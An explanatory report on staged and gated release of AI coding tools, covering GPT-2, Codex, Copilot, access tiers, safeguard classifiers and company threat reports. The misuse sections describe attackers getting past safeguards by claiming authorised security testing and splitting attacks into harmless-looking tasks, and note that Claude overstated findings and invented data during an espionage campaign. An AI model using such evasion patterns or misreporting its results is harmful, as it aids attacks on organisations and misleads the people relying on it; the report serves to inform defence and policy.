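# Staged and gated release of capable AI coding tools: criteria, access tiers and early-access evidence

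## What staged and gated release mean

In a staged release, a developer makes a model available in steps, to more users or with more abilities at each step. Under gated access, the developer gives a model, or some of its abilities, only to users who meet stated conditions. Many models instead go straight to general availability, the point at which any customer can use a model on ordinary terms. Staged release and gated access often go together, because the first step of a staged release is commonly a small gated group. A developer can also use either one alone, by publishing a weak version to everybody while holding back the strong one, or by keeping a gate in place indefinitely.

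The first well-known case came in 2019, when OpenAI, the company that later made ChatGPT, released a text generator called GPT-2 in stages. Most recent cases concern models that write and analyse computer code, because a model that is good at programming is also good at finding flaws in software and using them to break in.

### Four things a developer can restrict

A developer can limit when it releases a model, who may use it, which abilities it enables, and in what form it supplies the model. News reports tend to call a release with any of these limits "restricted", which hides large differences between them.

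With GPT-2, OpenAI mainly restricted the timing of the release. It published the model in four sizes over nine months, smallest first, and studied possible harms in the meantime, as Irene Solaiman describes in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it instead restricted who could use the model and for what. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the company offered a "gated research preview" to launch partners such as Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The terms limited them to cybersecurity work.

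Two months later Anthropic restricted abilities by releasing the same underlying model under two names with different safeguards. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public and gave Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. In Fable 5, certain requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and copying the model go to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the user sees a message when this happens. An access tier is defined by who the user is, what they may do and which safeguards apply, so Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are two access tiers.

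Whether a developer can reverse a release depends on how it supplies the model. A hosted model runs on computers that the developer or a cloud company controls, and users reach it through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues point out in *Beyond Release* (2025) that the provider can monitor this access, limit traffic and block a user at any time. An open-weight model is one whose parameters, the numbers that training produces, anyone can download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes such a release as irreversible. Hosting sites can delete their copies, but private copies remain. Their owners can retrain them to remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot make anyone install a fix.

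Anyone who downloads a model still needs the hardware to run it. Solaiman and colleagues estimated that running Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, took at least eight specialised chips, costing about $200,000, not including the servers to hold them. That cost would stop most individuals but not a well-funded criminal group, and smaller models need far less hardware.

### Why coding models raise the question

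Suppose an online shop has a page that displays a customer's order, chosen by a number in the web address. The shop's programmer asks a coding model to review the code, and the model replies that the page never checks whether the order belongs to the person asking for it. The programmer adds the missing check. But a stranger who obtains the same code and makes the same ordinary request gets the same correct answer, and learns from it that changing the number will reveal other customers' orders.

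The missing check is a vulnerability, a flaw in software that an attacker could use. The glossary entry *vulnerability* from NIST, the US standards agency, also includes weaknesses in an organisation's procedures and controls. An exploit is a working method of using a vulnerability to break into or damage a system; here it might be a short program that requests one order number after another. A patch is the change that removes the flaw. A zero-day is a vulnerability that is unknown to the software's maintainers and has no fix; the name refers to the zero days they have had to prepare one. Once the flaw becomes public, security specialists call it an n-day or one-day vulnerability, according to TechTarget's *zero-day (computer)*. It can still do harm because many users are slow to install patches.

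This kind of skill is dual use, meaning it helps with both defence and attack, and a developer cannot easily train it out of a coding model. Anthropic described Mythos Preview's security skill as a direct result of its broader ability to understand and modify complex software. The wording of a request also doesn't settle what the user wants. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could begin a responsible repair or a break-in. Several developers therefore now check the person as well as the request. In a trusted access programme, checked users get a model with some safeguards relaxed.

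Models differ in how far they can go from finding a flaw to exploiting it. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol on the Chromium and Firefox web browsers and reported in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that the model found bugs and some of the building blocks of an exploit but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. Mythos Preview went further and could find and exploit zero-days in major operating systems and browsers on its own, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model.

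The closer a request comes to a finished attack, the fewer innocent reasons there are for making it, but defenders do write exploits to confirm that a flaw is real and that a patch has closed it. In an example from OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber*, a user asks for a demonstration exploit for a published flaw in React, a widely used web toolkit. The default model may decline and instead offer a tool that checks for vulnerable versions. A separate warning directs users doing authorised security work to the access programme.

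### Safeguards and the documents that describe them

Developers train models to refuse clearly harmful requests, and some add safeguard classifiers, which are separate AI systems that detect risky requests or answers and block or redirect them. In GPT-5.6, the classifiers check an answer as the model generates it. If one detects a possible violation in a higher-risk case, the system may pause the answer while a larger model reviews the conversation, and it withholds the answer if the review finds a violation. Flagged activity can also lead OpenAI to review an account across many conversations, because a pattern of behaviour distinguishes a persistent attacker from a security researcher better than a single message does. OpenAI warned that these checks would sometimes delay or block legitimate work.

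A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. A universal jailbreak works across many kinds of request, while a narrow one works on few, so it is hard to judge the danger of a reported jailbreak without knowing which kind it is. Before the GPT-5.6 preview, OpenAI searched automatically for universal jailbreaks, using computing time equal to more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip. There was no common scale for comparing such findings. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* sets out an early draft of one, which the company began with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

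Two kinds of document record how a developer reached its decision. A system card reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards. The one for Mythos Preview is about 245 pages long, and Anthropic noted that it was the first it had published for a model it was not making generally available. A safety framework is a developer's written policy tying levels of dangerous ability to required safeguards. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, whose highest rating is Critical. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025.

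A developer's framework does not always determine whether it releases a model. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, but stated in a footnote to the system card that its policy had not required it to do so.

### The gradient of release and structured access

Solaiman describes AI release as a gradient of six levels, drawn from systems that developers announced between 2018 and 2022. The gradient replaces the contrast between "open" and "closed" that is common in public argument about AI release.

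| Level | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | At most an announcement or selected results | Google's image generator Imagen |
| Gradual or staged | Successive versions over a planned period | GPT-2 |
| Hosted | Use through the developer's own interface | The image generator Midjourney |
| Cloud-based or API | Requests from their own programs, sometimes with limited adaptation | OpenAI's language model GPT-3 |
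| Downloadable | The model, but not every other component, such as its training data | Meta's language model OPT-175B |
| Fully open | The model, data, code and documentation | The language model BLOOM |

More open release makes outside research and auditing easier but risks harder to control, while more closed release leaves more power with the few companies rich enough to build large systems. Solaiman treats gating as a further choice that a developer can add to hosted, API or downloadable access, and warns that it is unreliable for downloads because recipients can pass the files on. In 2022, Stability AI meant to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service first and publish the weights afterwards, but the weights leaked after 12 days.

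Staged release fits this scale a little awkwardly because it describes a schedule, while most of the other levels describe how a model is supplied. Solaiman notes that GPT-2 began as a staged release and ended as a downloadable model. Describing the schedule separately from the form of supply avoids this problem.

In *Structured Access*, Toby Shevlane (2022) asked instead how a developer could let people use a model without handing it over. A model is both information, in a file that people can copy, and a tool that does work. Publishing it gives away both, while structured access gives users only the tool. The developer needs "use controls", which govern who may do what with the model, and controls on modification and reproduction, because users could otherwise build a version without the use controls. Both kinds of control are much easier to maintain on a hosted service.

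Shevlane argues against relying on selective publication of dual-use know-how because people know either too little to use it at all or enough to use it for anything. Microsoft researchers, worried about offensive output, published the chatbot DialoGPT without the last piece of code needed to produce text, but users could find substitutes online. For a related reason, Shevlane does not count GPT-2 as structured access. Its smaller versions were worse at everything, not just at harmful tasks, and nothing stopped people from modifying them. Shevlane does count GPT-3, which OpenAI offered to approved users through an API.

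One objection to structured access is that it concentrates power in the companies that control the models. Shevlane answers that governments or independent bodies could set the rules of access, and that publishing a model lets each person use it freely but gives them no say over how others use it. The second point seems right, though limited. The first depends on institutions that someone has to create, and until then the company selling the model decides who may buy access.

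Later proposals keep the basic design. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) would limit the most capable systems to hosted or contractual access that is logged, revocable and subject to identity checks. It also proposes a ceiling above which nobody should build or deploy a system. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) extends tiers to open-weight models, which could be published only if they pass concrete safety tests.

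### Why developers restrict access

The reason developers state most prominently for restricting access to coding models is the danger of misuse. Anthropic gave this reason for Mythos Preview, arguing that the skills that help defenders would also speed up attacks if anyone could use them. Such a restriction should end when safeguards can separate defensive use from attacks well enough. *Expanding Project Glasswing* stated that, to Anthropic's knowledge, no developer yet had safeguards strong enough for general access to such a model.

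Another reason to limit release is that a model whose behaviour has not been fully tested might cause harm even without a malicious user. Before Anthropic let its staff widely use an early version of Mythos Preview, it held a 24-hour review to gain assurance that the model would not damage the company's internal systems. More testing can remove this reason without reducing the danger of misuse.

Developers may also restrict access because computing capacity is scarce or because doing so gives them a commercial advantage. They seldom cite the second reason themselves, although Shevlane judged that OpenAI had both commercial and safety motives for keeping GPT-3 behind an API. *Release tension*, an outside commentary, suggests that restricting Mythos Preview suited Anthropic for both reasons. The model cost five times as much to use as Opus 4.6, Anthropic's strongest public model at the time,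 which the commentary takes as a sign that it needed much more computing capacity. Makers of independent coding tools such as Cursor also cannot build on the model without access, which may push their customers towards Anthropic's own tools. These are inferences about motives. A high price may equally reflect what customers will pay, and a restriction can benefit a company that imposed it for some other reason.

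Finally, a government may ask a company to limit a release. In June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of approved partners, the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to do this before a launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

A release can be limited for several of these reasons at once, as GPT-5.6 was. OpenAI attributed the limited preview to the government's request and said it did not want such a process to become the long-term default. It also planned to use the preview to learn whether its safeguards hindered legitimate users. OpenAI announced a faster version of Sol, running on hardware from the chipmaker Cerebras, which it would offer only to selected customers at first while it expanded capacity. This limit was unrelated to security and could remain after the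 government dropped its objections.

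## The first staged releases: GPT-2, Codex and GitHub Copilot

### GPT-2 in four steps

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The company had trained the model to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages, and it could continue an opening passage in a matching style. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reported that about half of the samples were reasonable on familiar subjects such as Brexit, and warned of poor results on technical ones. OpenAI withheld the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters, along with the training data and training code, and published a version with 124 million parameters.

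OpenAI feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others, and automate abuse, spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money). It accepted that some researchers could reproduce the work, but believed that withholding the model would limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss what to publish. It called the decision an experiment and promised to discuss it again in six months.

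At this point, OpenAI had not announced a series of release steps. In May it revised its position and began to speak of a "staged release", MIT Technology Review reported. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) gave the fullest account of what followed.

| Month in 2019 | Parameters | Reason OpenAI gave |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Researchers could experiment while the larger models stayed private |
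| May | 355 million | The risk of misuse was well below that of the full model, and many groups could already train something similar |
| August | 774 million | OpenAI had found useful applications and little sign of misuse |
| November | 1.5 billion | People found its text only slightly more credible than the previous version's, there was still no strong evidence of misuse, and completing the plan would give other developers a test case |

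OpenAI listed the factors it weighed in its May decision, including how easily people could produce coherent text with each model size, how soon others might publish a similar model, and how much demand there was for beneficial uses. It set no threshold for any of them.

### What the monitoring found

OpenAI gave four universities and institutes access to the larger models, under a non-commercial legal agreement or through a secure interface. Cornell University studied whether readers believed the text. In an early test with hand-picked samples, 72% of one group judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. OpenAI said in August that such results made it more cautious. In a later Cornell survey, the three larger versions scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, and the small last increase made OpenAI more willing to publish the full model.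 That reasoning is reasonable for one step, but it could justify a long series of small increases without anyone asking whether the total was acceptable.

Terrorism researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained GPT-2 further on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist texts, and showed that it could then produce propaganda for each ideology. The University of Oregon worked on tests for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin worked on detecting machine-written text. OpenAI also built a detector, which recognised the full model's output about 95% of the time. The company had estimated that a working system would need 99.9% or better. A detector that wrongly flagged 5% of human writing would raise 50,000 false alarms on a website with a million human-written posts.

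OpenAI looked for misuse by monitoring websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate campaigns. Solaiman and colleagues found people discussing misuse, but no direct misuse and only a few explicit public plans for it. The people discussing it showed little technical understanding, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that this monitoring could not reveal much about skilled criminal groups or states, and noted that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models. The public also had only the weaker versions for most of the nine-month staged release, so the lack of observed misuse was limited evidence about the strongest version.

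### Was the delay publicity?

The day after OpenAI announced GPT-2, Jeremy Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, described a largely negative reaction among academics who worked on language. They argued that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except to attract media attention. The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* argued for publication and noted a flurry of coverage about AI research becoming "too dangerous to release". The same magazine also published a defence of OpenAI's decision, *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, which argued that fake text had never been so easy to produce and that developers had to start considering misuse before they released models.

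The charge that OpenAI delayed GPT-2 for publicity is hard to test. The delay certainly brought publicity, and Solaiman and colleagues believed that media attention had prompted the forum discussions of misuse. But if OpenAI had wanted only publicity, it would have had little reason to spend months negotiating research agreements or to publish the full model at the end.

The objection that others could copy GPT-2 has better support. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated it. A student at the Technical University of Munich planned to publish a copy but decided against it after talking to other researchers. Students at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that replication was feasible. By November, other organisations had released larger language models, and keeping GPT-2 private would have achieved very little. The delay gave the four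 partners some months to work, and it depended on other developers also choosing to be cautious.

OpenAI made all the release decisions and chose the partners itself. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) later proposed that a neutral "staged release board" choose the partners instead. Outside testers might appear to have a reason to keep quiet about bad results if the developer chose them and could withdraw their access. Solaiman and colleagues complained that every agreement needed detailed negotiation, and suggested vetting participants once and then giving them access to several models on the same terms.

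### Codex and its hazard analysis

People were already using GPT-2 for code completion. A former OpenAI intern built a tool called Deep TabNine by training it on about two million files from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. OpenAI then made its own model for code, Codex, which was a descendant of GPT-3 trained further on public code from GitHub. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) tested Codex on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems with automatic checks. The largest version solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt at each and 72.3% with 100 attempts at each.

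In the same paper's hazard analysis, Chen and colleagues worried more about bad code than about hacking. Codex could write code that looked correct but did not do what the user wanted, and a novice might not notice. When the user's own code contained subtle bugs, Codex tended to write worse code than it could have, and the gap was wider in larger models. Chen and colleagues judged that Codex did not materially lower the barrier to writing malware. They expected rate limits and abuse monitoring to manage the threat in the near term, but thought these measures might not keep up as models improved.

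*A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022) describes the method, which is adapted from safety engineering, in more detail. Assessors rate each hazard's severity from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor) and its likelihood from A (frequent) to E (improbable), and the combination determines what the organisation must do. In one sample entry, Codex continues a programmer's faulty code with further defects, which puts users of the finished software at risk. This hazard was rated 2B (critical and probable), which requires the organisation to stop operations and fix the problem immediately. With controls such as automatic security checks and training against malicious suggestions, the rating fell to 2C, which is still "undesirable", and senior managers must decide whether to accept the risk.

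Another entry covers a hostile group using Codex to help build a weapons system. The harm would be catastrophic, but Codex could handle only small, tightly specified tasks, so Khlaaf and colleagues rated the risk 1E, acceptable after management review. The main control was again a limit on the rate of use. They recommended such limits until developers had high confidence in their other safeguards, even if the limits hindered honest users. They also suggested classifiers to block malicious requests, an early version of the safeguards on later coding models. The ratings were informed guesses by people who worked or had worked at OpenAI, and the paper did not establish how much each control would reduce a risk.

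### The Codex private beta

On 10 August 2021, OpenAI opened Codex to selected businesses and developers, free of charge through its API (OpenAI, 2021). Applicants joined a waiting list, but OpenAI did not say how many people were on it. According to ZDNet's *OpenAI says 'Hello, World!' with private beta for Codex code generation tool*, the form asked for a name, an email address, a GitHub profile and a description of what the applicant wanted to build. OpenAI told applicants it would favour promising projects within its guidelines and people likely to explore the model in "broad, novel, and safe ways". It wanted to learn how they used Codex, what needed improvement and what safety concerns arose.

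Once admitted, a user could make up to 600 requests a minute. Anyone who wanted to release an app built on Codex had to submit it for review, even if OpenAI had already approved the same app with GPT-3. OpenAI therefore checked both the applicant and the product, though neither check resembled the identity checks it later introduced for security work.

The Codex beta lasted until March 2023, when OpenAI withdrew the models. Early users of these gated models had no assurance of continued access. Willison, in *OpenAI to discontinue support for the Codex API*, noted that users got three days' notice and thought this would shake their confidence in building on OpenAI's services.

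### The GitHub Copilot preview

Most programmers encountered Codex through GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as the user types. GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary, opened a technical preview with a limited number of places on 29 June 2021. Visual Studio Magazine (2021) reported that the testers were a small group and that GitHub planned to sell the product if the preview succeeded.

GitHub limited access to Copilot for practical reasons that had little to do with misuse. In *How long are the Github Copilot wait times?*, a forum thread, a user who had waited about three months was told that Copilot ran on advanced AI hardware and that GitHub wanted to learn how people used it and what it took to run at scale. GitHub also wanted a varied group of testers, so it did not admit people in order of application.

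When Copilot reached general availability on 21 June 2022, GitHub (2022) reported that more than 1.2 million developers had used the preview over 12 months, a figure that excludes people still on the waiting list. Copilot then cost $10 a month or $100 a year, and was free for verified students and maintainers of popular open-source projects. GitHub also reported that Copilot wrote nearly 40% of the code in files where it was switched on, for popular languages such as Python. ITPro's *GitHub makes Copilot generally available despite weak effectiveness* highlighted another GitHub figure, that developers accepted only 26% of Copilot's suggestions. The two figures can both be true because the first is a share of finished code, while the second is a share of all suggestions, including those a programmer ignores while typing.

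### Two studies from the preview period

Outside researchers could also join the preview, and some tested qualities of Copilot that GitHub's usage figures didn't measure. For *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) used the preview in August 2021 to test the security of Copilot's code. They wrote 89 unfinished programs, most of them based on a published list of the 25 most dangerous kinds of software weakness, and had Copilot complete each one up to 25 times. A typical program was a login page that had to look up a user in a database. A careless completion inserts whatever the visitor typed directly into the database command, which lets an attacker add their own commands. After discarding completions with serious syntax errors, the researchers checked the remaining 1,689 programs with GitHub's scanning tool CodeQL and by hand, and found that about 40% were vulnerable.

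Pearce and colleagues deliberately chose situations where a simple solution could go wrong, so the 40% figure does not describe all of Copilot's code. They did not measure how human programmers would do on the same tasks. Because they checked each program only for the weakness its situation was designed to test, and counted only definite cases, they could have missed other flaws. Chen and colleagues had examined only one type of insecure code in Codex and called for a larger study. The preview let an independent team carry one out about ten months before Copilot went on general sale.

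Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) also used preview access in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, which measured speed. Their randomised trial ran from 15 May to 20 June 2022, the day before Copilot became generally available. They asked 95 freelance programmers to write a simple web server in JavaScript and paid them more for finishing sooner. One group of 45 got Copilot, while the other 50 could use anything else, including internet searches. Among those who finished, the average time was 71 minutes with Copilot and 161 minutes without it, a reduction of 55.8%, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 21% to 89%.

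The trial covered one short, self-contained task and did not examine the quality of the code. Three of the four authors worked for Microsoft or GitHub. Random assignment still makes the trial better evidence than users' impressions. Participants estimated an average gain of 35%, well below the measured gain.

Later research found smaller gains in output. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review, reports that every study extending the work to a broader group of programmers found a smaller gain than the original figure, and that a large field experiment in three organisations found a gain about half as large. Another review, *The Role of GitHub Copilot on Software Development* (2025), describes a six-week experiment at ANZ Bank in which the group using Copilot finished tasks about 42% faster than a control group.

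### The research previews of 2025

By 2025 AI companies were offering coding agents, which edit files, run commands and test the results over many steps instead of only suggesting the next lines. Anthropic released Claude Code, a command-line agent, as a limited research preview in February 2025 and made it generally available in May. Anthropic said it wanted to see how programmers used Claude for coding so that it could improve later models.

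OpenAI released two agents under the Codex name. The first, Codex CLI, came out on 16 April and runs on the user's own computer. OpenAI published its source code, but the models behind it stayed on OpenAI's servers. On 16 May the company launched a cloud-based agent that can work on many tasks in parallel. It released this agent as a research preview, first to Pro, Enterprise and Team subscribers and from June to those on the cheaper Plus plan. Giving access in order of price suggests that capacity and revenue mattered more than safety in deciding who went first, and a subscription fee does not keep criminals out. The safety restriction was on what the agent could do. It had no internet access while working on a task at launch, but in June OpenAI let users turn that access on.

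Developers still stage releases of ordinary coding products this way. In June 2026, GitHub extended the preview of its Copilot app to all existing Pro, Pro+, Business and Enterprise customers, while new subscribers and free users had to wait (GitHub, 2026).

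## Misuse of coding agents that anyone could use

From May 2025, anyone who paid could use Claude Code, and its users included criminals and spies. Before developers began to gate coding models in 2026, most of what they knew about such misuse came from threat reports, in which a company describes accounts it has caught and banned. Anthropic published two of the most detailed reports in August and November 2025.

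### Extortion and job fraud

According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025), a criminal used Claude Code to steal data from organisations in several countries and threatened to publish it unless they paid. The operation may have affected at least 17 organisations within a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. Most of the demands were between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin. Claude Code looked for weak points, helped with the break-ins, sorted the stolen files and analysed victims' finances to work out how much to demand. The criminal's standing instructions to the model included a cover story about authorised security testing.

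Anthropic banned the accounts, began developing a classifier to detect this kind of activity, and shared technical details with partners so they could look for the same attacker. It did not say how it first noticed the operation or whether any victim paid.

Anthropic also gave no figure for the model's share of the work, and its descriptions of that share differ. Its threat intelligence lead, Jacob Klein, said that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", according to OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*. In November, Anthropic said that humans were still very much in the loop in the same kind of operation. Words like "autonomous" are therefore a poor guide to what the model did in such cases.

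The August report also covered North Korean workers who used Claude to get and keep remote programming jobs under false pretences, earning money for the state. Anthropic classified 61% of their activity as front-end development and 26% as general programming. A classifier built to detect hacking would not flag such requests. Anthropic found the accounts through public reporting and privately shared intelligence, which revealed who the users were.

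### The espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a second operation, which it attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) gives the fullest account.

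The attackers built a framework that divided each attack into small technical tasks and gave them to Claude separately, so that each one looked legitimate on its own. They also claimed to work for security firms that were testing defences. The deception worked until the sustained activity triggered Anthropic's detection systems. Over the next ten days, the company traced the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It then improved its classifiers and began work on systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

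Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, based on the pace and volume of requests and the pattern of activity. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness and preparing and carrying out a break-in, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In a shorter announcement with the same title, Anthropic estimated that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each campaign.

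These figures leave out the work of building the framework. People did that work, and Klein called it the hardest part of the whole system, according to CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. Klein also estimated that the attacks would otherwise have taken a team of about ten.

Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as a discovery, so the attackers had to check its results. Anthropic considered these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

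Anthropic kept Claude Code on general sale, arguing that the abilities the attackers had exploited were also crucial for defence. It noted that its own investigators had used Claude to analyse the data from the case. Five months later, it decided not to put Mythos Preview, a much stronger model, on general sale.

### What security researchers objected to

Many critics complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise. These are traces, such as the addresses of an attacker's servers, that other organisations can search for in their own records. Murray (2025) pointed out in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that without these indicators, defenders could not tell whether the same campaign had hit them. According to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, the security firm Volexity had published indicators a month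 earlier in its report on another group that it believed was using language models.

Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others with which it had information-sharing agreements. That may have protected those organisations, but everyone else still had no way to check the account. SC Media noted that the security community usually also looks for confirmation from third parties and government agencies, which can take time.

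Jen Easterly, a former director of the US government's cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic with disclosing the attacks but asked which tasks AI had accelerated and which the attackers could have done with standard tools. This objection is more serious for a release decision than the missing indicators, because it concerns what the model added. Klein's estimate of ten people comes closest to answering her question, but Anthropic did not publish the reasoning behind it.

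CyberScoop reported that Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, dismissed the techniques as "off-the-shelf things which have existing detections". Anthropic agreed that the attackers had relied overwhelmingly on standard open-source tools, but found this concerning because a model could now combine such tools without a team of experts. The low success rate gives Beaumont's view some support, but an attacker who can try 30 targets with little effort may be satisfied with a few successes.

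Anthropic also misstated the attack's speed in its announcement, giving it as thousands of requests per second. The next day it corrected this to thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused Anthropic of frightening people with dubious studies so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. Meta published open-weight models, so it also had an interest in the argument. Tiffany Saade, a researcher at Cisco, found it odd that state hackers would choose a closely monitored American product when they could build something in-house, and suspected that they wanted to be noticed. If Saade is right, the campaign may be a poor guide to what more secretive groups do.

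### The threat reports of 2026

Other companies had described less dramatic misuse. In October, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) described attackers and scammers who added AI to their existing methods. In November, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported that within the past year attackers had moved from using AI to save time to deploying malware that used AI to change its behaviour as it ran.

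OpenAI's next report, in February 2026, dealt mainly with scams and covert influence campaigns. Its summary, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), noted that attackers may use different companies' models at different stages of an operation, so a single company may see only part of it.

By May, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) was describing attackers' move from early experiments with AI to "industrial-scale" use. It also reported the first zero-day exploit that Google believed an attacker had developed with AI. Criminals planned to use it in a mass attack on a popular administration tool, but Google found the flaw and worked with the tool's maker to disrupt the plan. The criminals' own mistakes had probably also hindered them, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026). Google inferred the use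 of AI from the code's textbook style and invented severity score, and did not believe the criminals had used its own model, Gemini. Most attackers still used AI much as other people do, for research and troubleshooting.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covered operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Four of them show the range of attackers.

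| Attackers | Targets | Some of the results |
|---|---|---|
| An espionage group linked to Russia | More than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe | Theft of email records from at least eight organisations |
| A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | About 50 organisations | Theft of student data and citizens' records; discovery of several zero-days in a security product |
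| One French-speaking political activist | 42 political and media organisations and their suppliers | Internal access to at least 14 |
| Suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters | Companies including an airline and a software provider | Theft of data belonging to about 200 customers of the software provider |

The clearest change was that one person or a small group could attempt more. The attacks were mostly familiar, relying on stolen passwords, unpatched devices and deceptive emails, but Anthropic found that models now did much of the work that had once required a team. Some breaches took only two or three hours.

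There is less evidence that AI raised attackers' level of skill. The Chinese-speaking group's automated research produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in network equipment in one month, which would be a substantial output for a small team. But its members were not beginners. The two undergraduates were studying computing, and one had interned at a security company. More autonomy also did not always mean more harm, since a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins.

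These reports don't show how much the total number of attacks grew. Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable and new, and warned that they were not typical. It gave no overall count of malicious operations.

Anthropic published indicators for several of the 2026 cases, which partly answers the main complaint about its November report. Microsoft had also described one of the Russia-linked group's methods in July. Evidence from outside the AI companies remains rare. VPN Central's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation* summarises one example, an analysis of an attacker's own logs by the security firm OpenAnalysis. The attacker gave Claude broad, often vague goals, left it to plan and carry out most of the technical work, and repeatedly presented the work as authorised testing. This matches the pattern in Anthropic's reports, though one attacker's logs cannot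 show how common it is.

### What misuse reports can support

A threat report counts only the misuse that a company detects. If a company finds 20 operations one year and 40 the next, misuse may have doubled, or a better classifier may have caught twice the share. Attackers who run an open-weight model on their own computers leave no records with the model's developer. Detected cases may therefore over-represent people who are careless or who, as Saade suspected, do not mind being noticed.

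Stolen accounts hide misuse in another way. The French-speaking activist worked for a month using only stolen API keys, the codes that identify paying customers, so the activity appeared under legitimate users' names. Identity checks would have approved the keys' owners without stopping the activist. Thieves also target restricted models. Anthropic described a criminal who attacked about 30 AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen ways to reach a Claude model that was not yet public, all of which failed.

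The companies' interests could lead them to overstate or understate misuse in their reports. A dramatic case advertises a model's power and supports calls for regulation, but it also reveals that the company's safeguards failed. Outsiders cannot easily tell which interest had more influence, because the companies choose which cases to publish and hold most of the evidence.

Despite these limits, the 2025 cases showed that criminals and at least one apparently state-backed group would use a public coding agent for real attacks, and that they would pose as security testers and split attacks into harmless-looking pieces. Even without knowing how common such attacks are, developers have reason to monitor accounts over time and to verify claims of authorised work, as OpenAI's access programme for security specialists later tried to do.

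It is much harder to infer from these cases how much harm a stronger model would add. Anthropic defines "uplift" as the harm attackers cause with AI beyond what they would cause without it, but a threat report covers only attacks that used AI. The comparison has to come from judgement, such as Klein's estimate of ten people, or from experiments in which similar people use different tools.

In the 2025 cases, models also saved labour in attacks that used ordinary tools, which is a different danger from Mythos Preview's skill with zero-days. Google did not report its first AI-developed zero-day until a month after Anthropic announced it would withhold the model. When Anthropic made that decision, tests of the model's abilities were therefore more direct evidence than the record of past misuse. A model that finds zero-days easily might transform the work of a skilled group but add little for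 criminals who already get in with stolen passwords. A more reliable model might help both by reducing the checking that slowed the espionage campaign.

A lack of reported misuse is also hard to interpret. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had found no malicious hacking with its Fable or Mythos models, and it credited safeguards with greatly reducing the models' ability to perform harmful tasks. But Mythos had few users and Fable 5 had been public only since June, so attackers had had little opportunity to use either.

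## OpenAI's identity-checked access for security work

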